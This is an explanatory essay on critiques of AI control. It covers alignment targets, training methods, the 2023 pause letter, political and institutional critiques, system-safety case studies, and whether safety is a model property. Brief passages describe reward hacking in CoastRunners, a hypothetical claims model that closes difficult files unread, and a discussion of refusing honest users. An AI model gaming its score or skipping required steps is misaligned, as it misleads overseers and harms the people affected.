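# Critiques of Technical and Philosophical Approaches to Controlling AI

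## What it means to control AI, and how the work was divided

Controlling artificial intelligence (AI) means keeping AI systems, and the business of building them, subject to human decisions. Two kinds of work usually go by that name. Computer scientists work on technical alignment, which is research on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals or follow the principles that people give them. Moral philosophers work on the normative question of which goals, values or principles an AI system ought to have, and who may decide. Critics of this work come from philosophy, computer science, safety engineering and political economy, which studies how ownership, markets and state power shape what a society produces and who benefits. They argue that one or both kinds of work are misdirected. The critics and the researchers disagree partly over facts and partly because they use the word "control"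 for different things.

### Three kinds of control

*Control of behaviour* exists when an AI system does what its operators intend and stops when they tell it to. *Control of development* exists when identifiable people or organisations decide which AI systems to build, how fast and for what use. *Public control* exists when the people AI affects have an effective say in its development and use. An imaginary case shows how easily one kind can exist without the others.

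Suppose a government agency that pays disability benefits buys a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to process claims. To save money, its managers instruct the model to refuse every claim with a missing document, without exception, and to send a one-line refusal. The model follows these instructions, and it stops when a manager suspends it for an afternoon. A claimant whose hospital has mislaid her file loses her income and cannot find out why. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, described automated decision systems as part of a power structure in which the affected person often cannot know how the system reached its output.

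The agency has complete control of the model's behaviour. If misalignment means departing from a target fixed beforehand, the model is not misaligned, because it met the target the managers set. Yet the claimants have no say at all. Control of development may also be missing. The agency chose from the models on sale, and if this model's developer releases a new version every few months mainly because its rivals do, it is hard to say who chose the pace.

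In another version of this case, the company's directors decide precisely what to build and when, but the model they ship was trained to clear claims quickly and closes difficult files without reading them. The directors control development but not the model's behaviour, and the claimants still have no say. Alternatively, a new law might let claimants' representatives set the rules for using the model, and they require a human hearing before any refusal. If the model skips the hearing in one case out of fifty, the public controls the policy but nobody fully controls the model's behaviour. Public control is the hardest of the three to have alone. Claimants can govern how one agency uses a model even if nobody decides the pace of the industry, but a say in development has little effect unless somebody is actually making the decisions.

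### From one warning to two jobs

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose book *Cybernetics* dealt with control and communication in organisms and machines, lectured on automation in Chicago in December 1959. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. His evidence was a program that played checkers. Simple versions gave fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility. A learning version periodically worked out from past games which weights would have best matched winning, then played on with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

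Wiener argued that when a machine revises its own strategy, its designer no longer understands how it reaches its results. Because the machine also works faster than people do, the designer may regain that understanding only after the damage is done. Being able to switch the machine off is then not enough, because the operator does not know when to do it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine trained on war games that wins on points at the cost of national survival. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had better check beforehand whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

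That sentence raises the problems of getting a purpose into the machine intact and of knowing what one really desires. Wiener did not examine who "we" are. Whose purpose the machine serves is the whole difficulty in the benefits agency, but the question never comes up in the bottle factory, where the owner both sets the purpose and suffers the consequences. Wiener also briefly discussed the control of development. He ended on the pace of science, and called it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

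Sixty years later, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, treated the two problems as separate tasks in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. The technical task is to build values or principles into AI systems so that the systems reliably act as they should, and the normative task is to decide which values or principles, if any, people ought to encode. The technical task includes dealing with reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Gabriel's example was an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race.

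On the normative side, he showed that "aligned" can mean at least six things, each after the first addressing a problem with the one before it.

| Target | What the system does | A difficulty Gabriel raised |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Literal obedience can defeat my purpose, as King Midas found |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed, or mean harm |
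| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows I prefer | People choose things that hurt them, and lower their hopes to fit hard lives |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt others |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for me | What is good for me may wrong somebody else |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

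Gabriel wrote most of this list with one person and one machine in mind. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observed that most technical discussion has the same focus, and called for serious thought about alignment with a whole society. This matters in the case of the benefits agency, where the model faithfully follows the managers' instructions and intentions, but the claimants' interests count only if someone decides they should.

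Gabriel doubted what he called the "simple thesis", that engineers could finish the technical part first and load whatever values people chose afterwards. His doubt came from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect as much total reward as it can over time. Act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness, has much the same structure. Rights, however, rule out certain acts no matter how much they would add to the total, and Gabriel thought it might be hard to guarantee that a system built around maximising would respect them. The engineers' choice of method may therefore narrow the choice of values. Letting a system infer its values from human behaviour doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose whose behaviour it learns from, and a record of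 what people do can't establish what they ought to do.

Technical researchers adopted both the division and the doubt about it. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) separates choosing a target from building a system that meets it, but also gives a practical reason why the two interact. Data about different targets differ in cost and reliability, so the choice of target affects which techniques are feasible.

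### How companies train models towards a target

Developers first train a language model to predict text, so it can continue almost any kind of writing, useful or vile. To push it towards a target, they have people compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. Engineers use many such judgements to train a reward model, a separate program that scores answers. They fit it so that the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Nobody has to state the target in full, because the raters' choices and any guidance the company gave them define it. As with CoastRunners, the score only stands in for what people want, and an answer can please a rater without being true or useful.

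Other training starts from written principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began using a list of them in 2023. The philosopher Oisín Keohane explained in the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude's constitution* (2026) that the model learned to criticise and revise its own answers against the list, whereas developers had otherwise paid people to label harmful outputs. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that gives reasons for its principles, hoping that a model trained on reasons will cope better with unforeseen cases. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude models use this document to generate training material for later versions, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*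 (2026) describes a chain of command that ranks instructions by authority, so that a user can change the model's tone but cannot override a hard safety rule. OpenAI uses the Spec in both training and testing, and admits that its models fall short of it. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

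Moral philosophers can contribute here because writing a target for a model constantly raises ethical problems. Müller counts a problem as ethical only when people do not readily know the right thing to do, and OpenAI concedes that intelligence alone does not settle how to trade one value against another. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the full text of Anthropic's document, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues ask Claude to put human oversight above its wider ethical principles. They argue that training is imperfect, so any given model may have bad values or mistaken views, and that a good person in that position would accept being stopped. Askell and Carlsmith both appear in Daily Nous's *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), a list that also names Gabriel and several colleagues at Google DeepMind. In a comment under that list, the philosopher Samuel Elgin describes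 humbler work: giving models moral dilemmas, pressing them on the weak points of their arguments, and writing up for the firm what went well and badly. Keohane says that philosophy supplies the content and training supplies a way to check whether the model has learned it. He notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how much the constitution changes Claude's behaviour.

All of this concerns control of behaviour, and the companies still write the rules. OpenAI revised its Spec again in October 2026, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within what remains. OpenAI invites public comment and has changed the document in response, but its own staff approve the final wording.

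### The 2023 open letter

An open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), brought the wider meanings of control into public argument. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published it in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Work on less powerful systems could continue. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. Signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

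The signatories used all three senses of control within two paragraphs without separating them. They warned of digital minds that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control", which concerns behaviour. They described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race", which concerns development. They also insisted that decisions of this size must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", which is a demand for public control. Their remedies mixed the three senses too. They wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. They also wanted developers to focus on making existing systems "aligned, trustworthy, and loyal", though the benefits agency's model is already loyal.

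No government imposed the moratorium, and companies have since released many models more powerful than GPT-4. In 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. That statement has 134,015 signatures. Critics still mostly criticize the earlier letter, because it used the phrase "out of control". They argue that if particular people are running the race, calling it out of control excuses them.

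### The positions in dispute

The political critique holds that a few companies and governments already control AI, and that talk of runaway machines draws attention away from them. The institutional critique holds that safety depends as much on the organisations and rules around a model as on the model itself. A system can fit its operator's aims (direct alignment) without serving everyone else it affects (social alignment). *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) therefore treats alignment as neither merely an engineering task nor a search for the "correct" values. A more radical argument, from computer science and philosophy, is that nobody can define alignment precisely or guarantee it, and that alignment would not be enough even if somebody could. Defenders of technical alignment answer that laws and institutions cannot govern a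 system whose behaviour nobody can direct. Sceptics about ethical theory doubt that a discipline with so many unresolved disagreements can determine what engineers should build. Defenders of moral philosophy reply that every model reflects some choice of values, whether or not anyone made it openly. Gabriel proposes looking for a fair process for choosing values instead of the one true moral theory.

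## The political critique: a few people already control AI

In 2024, the geographer Federico Cugurullo argued that particular people control the race to build AI, disputing the 2023 pause letter's description of a race that nobody controlled. Using ideas from Karl Marx, he argued that the usual picture of alignment, in which humanity must find a way to make powerful machines act on human values, rests on three misconceptions: that AI acts on its own volition, that its development is out of control, and that better algorithms and better ethics are the remedy.

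Cugurullo argues that machines have no will, so human choices must determine what AI does and how fast it develops. A powerful minority of rulers, officials and executives makes those choices. Most people have no part in them, including the underpaid workers who help to train AI systems and the social media users whose personal data those systems use. On this view, some humans have always controlled AI, and the task is to give everyone else a say rather than to regain control from machines. Because improving algorithms or ethical codes will not give them that say, he concludes that the alignment problem is political.

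Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* makes the same complaint. It says that virtually every influential American who speaks about AI presents it as in some basic way out of control, while most scholars of technological change think that society shapes technology.

Cugurullo asserts, in effect, that a few people control the development of AI and the public does not. His claim that humans already control AI seems to cover its behaviour as well, which is the weakest part of his argument.

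### Machines that seem to have a will

Cugurullo calls the first misconception animism, the belief that objects have life and intentions of their own. He finds it in every big technological change since the Industrial Revolution. Even Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, pictured the factory's machinery as a monster with giant limbs and a demonic power. In the 1980s people wrote about home computers as partners that talked and acted. Siri and Alexa now come with names and voices. Cugurullo thinks this happens because hardly anyone who uses a new machine understands it, and crediting it with a personality takes much less effort than learning how it works.

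This history explains why people would believe that machines have wills even if none did. But the fear of losing control of what machines do doesn't depend on that belief. The boat in CoastRunners circled for points without wanting anything, and the checkers program that impressed Wiener had no ambitions when it beat its programmer. Cugurullo also makes an important concession when he cites the computer scientist Sam Bowman to show how obscure AI is. Bowman thinks that any precise explanation of a language model's behaviour would be too complex for a human to understand. That is very close to the situation Wiener warned about, and a reader who rejects animism entirely can still find it worrying.

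The political theorist Langdon Winner, on whom Cugurullo relies heavily, was more sympathetic to the animists. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) traced the idea of technology out of control through two centuries of literature and political thought. He thought the living machine of fiction stood for something real, namely human effort that has passed into a device and escaped human direction. One of his examples comes from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, in which engineers have recorded the movements of a skilled machinist, Rudy Hertz, so that a computer can do his job. Rudy watches the keys of a player piano move by themselves and remarks that you can almost see a ghost sitting there. His own skill is similarly at work in the factory without his direction.

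### The master behind the machine

Cugurullo draws on Marx to explain whose will is at work if the machine has none. As Winner explains it, Marx thought that factory workers put their strength and skill into products and machines that belonged to somebody else, and then met their own power again as a hostile force. In *The German Ideology*, Marx wrote of human products "growing out of our control, thwarting our expectations". Winner calls this the first coherent theory of autonomous technology, but warns against making too much of it, because Marx thought mastery had passed to the capitalist class rather than disappeared. In *Capital*, immediately after describing machinery as a monster, Marx introduces a human "master" who cannot think of the machinery apart from his monopoly of it.

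Cugurullo borrows a formula for this from the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, that a machine is a social relation and not a thing. A power loom is a physical object, but in a mill it also comes with an arrangement about who owns it, who tends it and who keeps the proceeds. The same loom in a weavers' cooperative would come with a different arrangement. Pasquinelli's *Vectors for Workers* (2026) takes inspiration from the part of *Capital* where Marx treats machinery as a means of producing relative surplus value, the extra that employers gain when workers need less of the working day to produce the equivalent of their wages. Anyone who thinks about machines this way will ask whom an AI system enriches before asking what goals it might have.

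Cugurullo gives Marx's master a broader role than Marx does. In *Capital*, the master is quarrelling with his "hands" and reminds them that theirs is a low grade of skilled work that others could soon learn. The passage shows that owning the machinery gives an employer power over workers, but not that he can predict what the machinery will do or that any single master sets the pace of an industry. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Marx describes capitalists in "the most furious combat" with one another for markets.

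Later Marxists also doubted that it was enough to identify who controls a technology. According to *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, early readers of Marx assumed that the politics of a technology depended simply on who owned it. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse objected that interests in domination shape how the apparatus itself is built. For example, if the benefits agency's model had learned in training to close difficult files unread, it would keep doing so under a kinder manager until somebody retrained it. Today's critics also disagree about how secure the powerful are in their position. *AIgemony* (Bahrami, 2025) argues that the dominance AI brings is unstable and does not automatically benefit the ruling elite.

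### What Winner actually argued

Cugurullo presents Winner as insisting that people cannot have lost control over technological change, because human motives and decisions always lie behind it. Cugurullo also quotes the line that behind modernization there are always modernizers.

Both statements are in Winner's book, but they come from a paragraph that opens "Under the voluntarist way of looking at things", where he summarises the view that people freely choose the course of technology. He grants that this view sounds like common sense, then raises a difficulty. The same scholars who celebrate free choice also describe industrialisation as a process that nobody can stop or reverse, and they rarely notice the conflict. Winner wanted to know whether there are points in technical change at which no guiding human will determines the result.

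Winner also criticized theories that technology develops independently of human choice. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul had argued that technique, meaning the whole body of efficient methods, now develops by its own laws. Winner built on Ellul but thought his formulations idiosyncratic and often flawed. He was more critical of theories in which technology evolves like a biological species. He pointed out that they assume their conclusion that human choice doesn't matter, because they start from categories that leave no room for it.

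Winner's alternative was drift, in which engineers and companies develop many technologies for their own narrow purposes, and these technologies then interact in ways that nobody anticipated. Nobody controls their combined effects, even though each user controls a particular device. In a democracy, people who stand to lose from a change can ordinarily organise against it, but drift undermines this remedy because they often discover the harm only after it has become hard to undo. Winner gave air pollution as an example.

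Some of this supports Cugurullo's argument, because Winner thought that much drift was negligence. City governments, for instance, could have foreseen and limited the rising noise of traffic, but did not. Cugurullo quotes Winner's remark that technology always does more than we intend, and uses it to explain why people feel powerless. He leaves out the rest of the sentence, in which Winner adds that we know this so well that it has become part of our intentions. People who introduce a technology count on unplanned benefits and put up with unplanned harms. The full sentence would have supported Cugurullo's argument better, since it implies that innovators are responsible for harms they never specifically planned.

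Winner's theory of reverse adaptation is much harder to fit into the political critique. Winner argued that large technical organisations often adjust their ends to suit the means they already have, which reverses the usual assumption that a society chooses its ends and then finds the means. After the Moon landings, NASA had an enormous organisation and no comparable task, so it proposed a space shuttle, trips to the planets and colonies in space. Electricity companies advertised appliances that used a lot of power while warning of an energy crisis. Identifiable people made all these decisions, but they made them because their organisations needed to keep going, and new executives would have felt the same need.

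That is why Winner thought "Who governs?" was not the only question worth asking. According to The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he preferred to ask "What governs?", meaning which constraints and requirements shape an advanced society whoever holds power, and he considered this the most crucial problem in the politics of technology. Cugurullo wants researchers to find out exactly who controls the production of AI, but Winner would have thought a list of those people useful but incomplete. He did not regard the loss of control as an illusion, and at the end of his chapter on complex systems he wrote that it is sometimes the faith that "man controls technology" that is irrational.

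### Governments, a desert city and smart cities

Cugurullo allows that technological development may have a little inertia, but says that people mostly drive it deliberately, much as Henry Ford made speed a principle of his car factories. For evidence, he looks for the people pushing AI in countries, regions and cities.

For countries, he cites Bareis and Katzenbach's comparison of the national AI strategies of China, the United States, Germany and France. All four governments present themselves as directing AI development. They also have real means of doing so, such as research grants and, in the American case, restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. This is good evidence that governments try to steer AI, but weaker evidence that they succeed, since a strategy document sets out what a government hopes will happen. A government that restricts chip exports to hold back a rival's programme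 also evidently does not control that programme, and four governments can each direct their own programme without any of them directing AI development as a whole.

Cugurullo's regional case is Neom, a cluster of new cities and infrastructure planned for north-western Saudi Arabia. It was to include The Line, a city 170 kilometres long in which algorithms and robots would run the services and robots would hold citizenship. Cugurullo treats the plan as the work of one man, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs Neom. The prince is relatively young and has many opponents, and in Cugurullo's account he hurried the project to consolidate his power before they could react. If that is right, the project's speed came from a political calculation, not from any momentum in the technology.

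Neom has gone badly since. Lrytas' *Ambicingiausias pasaulio miesto projektas pakibo ant plauko* (2026) reported in June that work on The Line would stop for at least four years. Gulf Times' *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026), which carries a Reuters report from October, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the kingdom had indefinitely shelved the $2.5 billion football stadium planned for The Line. It adds that Yasir Al-Rumayyan, who runs the state investment fund that owns Neom, confirmed in April that The Line was no longer a priority but denied that the fund had cancelled any projects. The fund had already begun turning to investments that pay off sooner, and the war with Iran has since put the kingdom under heavy pressure. Hochwarth's *The Line wird immer kleiner* (2026) attributes the standstill to cost, engineering and politics.

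This partly supports Cugurullo, because a project with a momentum of its own would not have stopped when its owner's priorities changed. But the crown prince had about as much formal authority over Neom as anyone could have, and financial and engineering problems have still kept him from building his city, at least for now. The case is also weak evidence about AI itself. Neom was a construction project that was meant to use a great deal of AI, and its troubles have not visibly slowed the companies that build the most capable models.

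Cugurullo finds that no single group controls Chinese smart cities. He cites research by Zhang, Bates and Abbott on the many groups behind these projects, in which city governments and technology companies pursue different but compatible aims. The companies, he says, have to keep innovating to survive in a ruthless market. The city governments tend to follow strategies set by the State Council, China's central government. Residents have little input. The point about residents, which concerns public control, is convincing, but the others fit awkwardly with his thesis. A company that must innovate or go under makes choices but is hardly free to slow down, and a city government that follows instructions from Beijing has not set the direction. Cugurullo identifies who makes the decisions but does not show how much they could have decided differently.

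### The boiler and its owner

The third misconception concerns the remedy. Cugurullo argues that if a minority already controls AI, better algorithms and finer principles address the wrong problem. He particularly criticizes the growing business of AI ethics. He says its experts seldom oppose the spread of AI and leave companies free to go "ethics shopping", picking the principles that suit them.

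He has not shown enough to justify this step. Suppose a factory owner buys a steam boiler, decides how hard to run it and keeps the profits. One morning a seam gives way and the boiler explodes. The owner chose how to run the boiler, but he did not choose the explosion and would have paid to prevent it. A boiler doesn't need a will of its own to explode against its owner's wishes. If the town took over the factory, different people would profit and somebody might inspect the boiler more often, but the seam would be no stronger until someone who understood metal and steam strengthened it.

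A defender of technical alignment can say the same about AI. Somebody can control its development without anybody controlling its behaviour. People chose the game, the score and the training method for the CoastRunners agent, but none of them wanted the result. Identifying who owns today's systems, as political economy does, cannot establish how often they depart from everyone's purposes, which requires experiments and incident records.

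Winner gives a historical example of the same gap. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered Germany's general mobilisation, which started a long-prepared plan for war on two fronts. Later that day he heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and he ordered his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west. Moltke replied that this was impossible because the railway timetables had taken a year to prepare and changing them would turn the army into a disorganised mob. Cugurullo could fairly answer that the obstacle was a general with his own plans, and Winner himself mentions evidence that the army could have halted. Even so, the Kaiser had full authority to start the operation but lacked the knowledge to overrule his expert and stop it. Company directors may be in the same position if their engineers tell them that nobody can say how a model will behave.

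Defenders of the political critique can best reply that whoever could have chosen not to run a dangerous machine is responsible for what it does. Suppose a factory owner's boiler explodes. He knew that boilers sometimes burst, but he lit this one because he would keep the profits, while his workers stood next to it. He could not predict the explosion, but that does not excuse him, because the uncertainty was a reason to leave the boiler unlit or wait until someone had tested the seams. A company is likewise responsible if it warns the public that it cannot reliably control its models and then trains a more powerful one.

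Winner supports this well in a part of his book that Cugurullo does not use. He reads Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* as a story about responsibility. In the novel, unlike the films, the creature is gentle when it wakes. Victor Frankenstein runs out of the laboratory in horror and leaves the house the next morning without making any arrangements for the creature. It kills later, after people have rejected it. Victor has lost control of it by then, but Winner still holds him responsible because he released something powerful into the world without considering its place there.

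Winner also described how easily people in a large organisation can escape such responsibility. Those closest to a harmful act say they were only following orders, and those in charge say they did not know. Programmers have another excuse. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program that Wiener discussed, maintained that computers do only what their programmers instruct. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky replied that a programmer may set up an evolving system without understanding its limits, and so deserves neither full credit nor full responsibility for what it does. This alarmed Winner, who asked what would then keep such a program from doing harm. Lawmakers can partly remove this excuse by making owners pay for damage whether or not they were careless, which gives owners a reason to learn about seams.

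Someone can be answerable for a machine without controlling it. Liability may be enough for ordinary boilers, because the damage is local and the next owner learns from it. It would be a poor safeguard against the disasters that the pause letter's signatories feared, because there might be nobody left to sue afterward. The rejoinder also assumes that someone could decline, but an owner who shuts down his own boiler doesn't stop his competitors from running theirs.

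Cugurullo states his conclusion inconsistently. In some passages he says only that computer science and philosophy cannot solve the alignment problem alone, and he treats politics as something to add to them. In others he concludes that alignment is not a problem for computer science or philosophy at all. The boiler example counts against the stronger claim but not the weaker one. An engineer can estimate the chance that a boiler next to a school will burst in a given year, but the parents have at least as good a claim as the owner to decide whether that chance is small enough. Cugurullo wants citizens to make such decisions about AI, as he thinks they have begun to do in Barcelona and San Francisco, and to be able to refuse a use of it altogether.

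## The institutional critique: safety depends on more than the model

Some critics, including economists, safety engineers and computer scientists, accept the weaker of Cugurullo's conclusions, that computer science and philosophy cannot solve the alignment problem alone. They do not share his low opinion of the technical work, and they agree that engineers should keep trying to make models behave well. But they doubt that this is the main problem, because the same model can be harmless in one organisation and dangerous in another.

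### Whose goals count

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, pointed out that researchers who talk of aligning AI with "our" goals rarely say who "we" are. In their terms, a system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to other people. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, the economists' term for effects on people who neither agreed to them nor are compensated.

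In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network longer, and it makes its users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he doesn't mind and leaves it running, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is social. The program and the polarisation are the same in both versions, so an engineer who examined only the program could not tell which failure occurred.

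Social alignment needs some account of what society wants. Economists sometimes use a social welfare function, which gives every available choice a score. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's well-being, W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the well-being of the worst-off person, W = min(u₁, …, uₙ). The two can rank policies differently. For example, a policy that leaves two people with well-being of 9 and 2 scores higher than one that leaves them with 5 and 5 on the utilitarian function (11 to 10), but lower on the Rawlsian one (2 to 5).

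It may also be impossible to combine people's preferences into a single ranking. Suppose an insurance company asks its customers whether it should pay all doubtful claims, investigate them or refuse them. A third of the customers prefer paying to investigating and investigating to refusing. Another third prefer investigating to refusing and refusing to paying. The rest want low premiums and hate bureaucracy, so they prefer refusing to paying and paying to investigating. Two-thirds then prefer paying to investigating, two-thirds prefer investigating to refusing, and two-thirds prefer refusing to paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can always avoid such cycles while meeting a few mild conditions, unless it lets one person dictate the result.

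Korinek and Balwit therefore set a weaker requirement, defining a system as socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings on which society generally agrees. For example, all three groups may agree that any of these policies is better than refusing claims the company knows to be valid. Where people are divided, the definition gives no answer, so laws and political institutions have to settle the question.

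### One insurer, three faults

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix applies economists' model of delegation to people and AI systems. In that model, a principal, such as a company's owner, gives a task to an agent, such as a manager, who may have different aims and may know things the principal doesn't. LaCroix argues that misalignment can arise in three places: the objectives people give the system, the information they have about it, and the choice of principals, meaning whose interests count. He calls these axes because progress along one does not guarantee progress along the others.

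For example, an imaginary home insurer wants a system that pays valid claims for water damage and refuses invalid ones. Nobody has a record of which past claims were valid, so the engineers train the system to make decisions that customers don't appeal. It learns to refuse claims from elderly people and recent immigrants, who seldom appeal. The objective is at fault, because the engineers replaced what the company wanted with something easy to count. LaCroix's own example is predictive policing, which uses arrest records as a measure of crime. Those records mostly show where the police have been, so the system sends officers back to the same districts, where they make more arrests.

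The insurer repairs its objective by paying inspectors to investigate a random sample of claims and retraining the system on their findings. Then a storm floods thousands of homes, and the system misjudges a kind of damage it has rarely processed. LaCroix borrows three forms of missing information from economics, and all three affect the insurer. It bought the system based on a test that contained no storm claims (adverse selection). Its staff cannot see which features of a photograph led to a refusal (moral hazard). By the time a customer complains, the plaster has dried and a builder has replaced the floor, so no court can establish who was right (non-verifiability).

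Suppose the insurer deals with this too by testing the system on old storm claims, keeping better evidence and having an independent auditor examine the results. The managers now know that the system behaves as they wish. It attributes damage to a slow leak, which the policy does not cover, whenever a leak might have contributed. Customers want doubtful cases decided in their favor. The auditor finds no errors, and families with ruined kitchens still get no money.

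Giving the insurer's customers seats on the committee that decides doubtful cases would not help by itself either. If the insurer still trained the system on appeals, the system would still refuse the people who don't complain. Repairs can also interfere with each other. A target that weighs several groups' interests is harder to specify, and a system complex enough to follow it may be harder to inspect. LaCroix expects these problems to get worse as models become more general, are used in more settings and affect more varied people. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because scientists could state its task formally and few people had a direct stake in it.

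He concludes that alignment is primarily a social and political problem that institutions must keep managing because nobody can solve it permanently. Even the fair process that Gabriel recommends for choosing values would mainly settle whose interests count, and engineers could still turn a fair decision into a poor training target.

The insurer's troubles show that engineering is not enough, but they don't show that it is the smaller part of the job. People had to discover how the system failed on storm claims and retrain it. A law requiring insurers to explain their refusals achieves little if nobody knows how to extract the explanation from the model. LaCroix accepts that his account complements technical work. He is less convincing when he argues that nobody can measure misalignment with complex objectives. His reason is that anyone with a reliable measure could use it to design a better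 target. That may rule out a complete measure, but an inspector can still learn something important without one, for example by finding forty wrongful refusals.

### Accidents and the people around the software

Safety engineers came to a similar view by studying accidents. System safety, a discipline Nancy Leveson pioneered, treats safety as a property of equipment, people, procedures and organisations working together. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from her work.

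*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares real failures with a list of technical safety problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the test driver had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review drivers' behaviour but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the Autopilot software did not distinguish a white truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden it, but he had come to rely on it and did not react.

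Raji and Dobbe stress that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, so they should have expected the software to fail and made sure someone would catch the failure. This criticism is fair, though software that recognised the pedestrian would probably also have saved her. The two crashes also weaken the case for relying on safeguards outside the model, since Uber's managers and Tesla's driver were those safeguards and they failed.

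Their third case is a cancer centre in Houston that spent $62 million over five years on an adviser built with IBM's Watson. Privacy laws blocked access to patients' records, so the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles. Doctors then revised the guidelines for lung cancer after a trial of a new drug in 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations, and no doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients before the project ended. Raji and Dobbe suggest that some jobs do not suit machine learning.

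Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applied the same argument to the first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), to which 96 experts contributed. He objected that the report left the user out of its definition of a system and mostly treated safety as the reliability of a model's outputs. Reliability is not sufficient for safety, because a face-recognition system that never errs is more useful to someone persecuting a minority. He thinks it is not necessary either, since airlines fly safely with weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong. Pilots can do this because they get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

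The aviation example proves a little less than Dobbe wants. Pilots can tolerate a bad forecast because their instruments and training do not share its errors, so the system still needs some reliable parts. His practical advice is stronger. Leveson warned of a "curse of flexibility", in which programmers keep adding functions to software until nobody understands what it should do. Dobbe thinks general-purpose models are the extreme case, and recommends simpler, purpose-built systems wherever a failure could kill. He also credits the report with mentioning system safety, but regrets that its summary omits it.

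### An email that may be marketing or fraud

In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model's safety depends on the context in which it is used. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a friendly email that reminds an employee of a deadline and asks her to open an attachment. The request could come from an honest colleague or from a thief who has hidden malicious software in the attachment. The wording would be the same and the model never sees the attachment, so to be sure of refusing the thief it would have to refuse everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters and lists of dangerous websites.

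They limited the claim mainly to misuse, from malicious acts such as fraud to students cheating on homework, and denied that training models to refuse is useless. They also made an exception for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. At first they included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but a reader objected that a model cannot know whether the subject consented, just as it cannot know what is in the email's attachment. They agreed and corrected the essay, but added that it is reasonable for a model to refuse to produce any nude images, though not to refuse to write any emails.

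That correction weakens the slogan. The model lacks context in both cases, but they differ in how much honest users lose when it refuses everybody. Where they lose little, a safeguard inside the model makes sense even though the model cannot tell good requests from bad. Cullen (2024) drew much the same conclusion in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements do not help anyone decide where a given safeguard should go.

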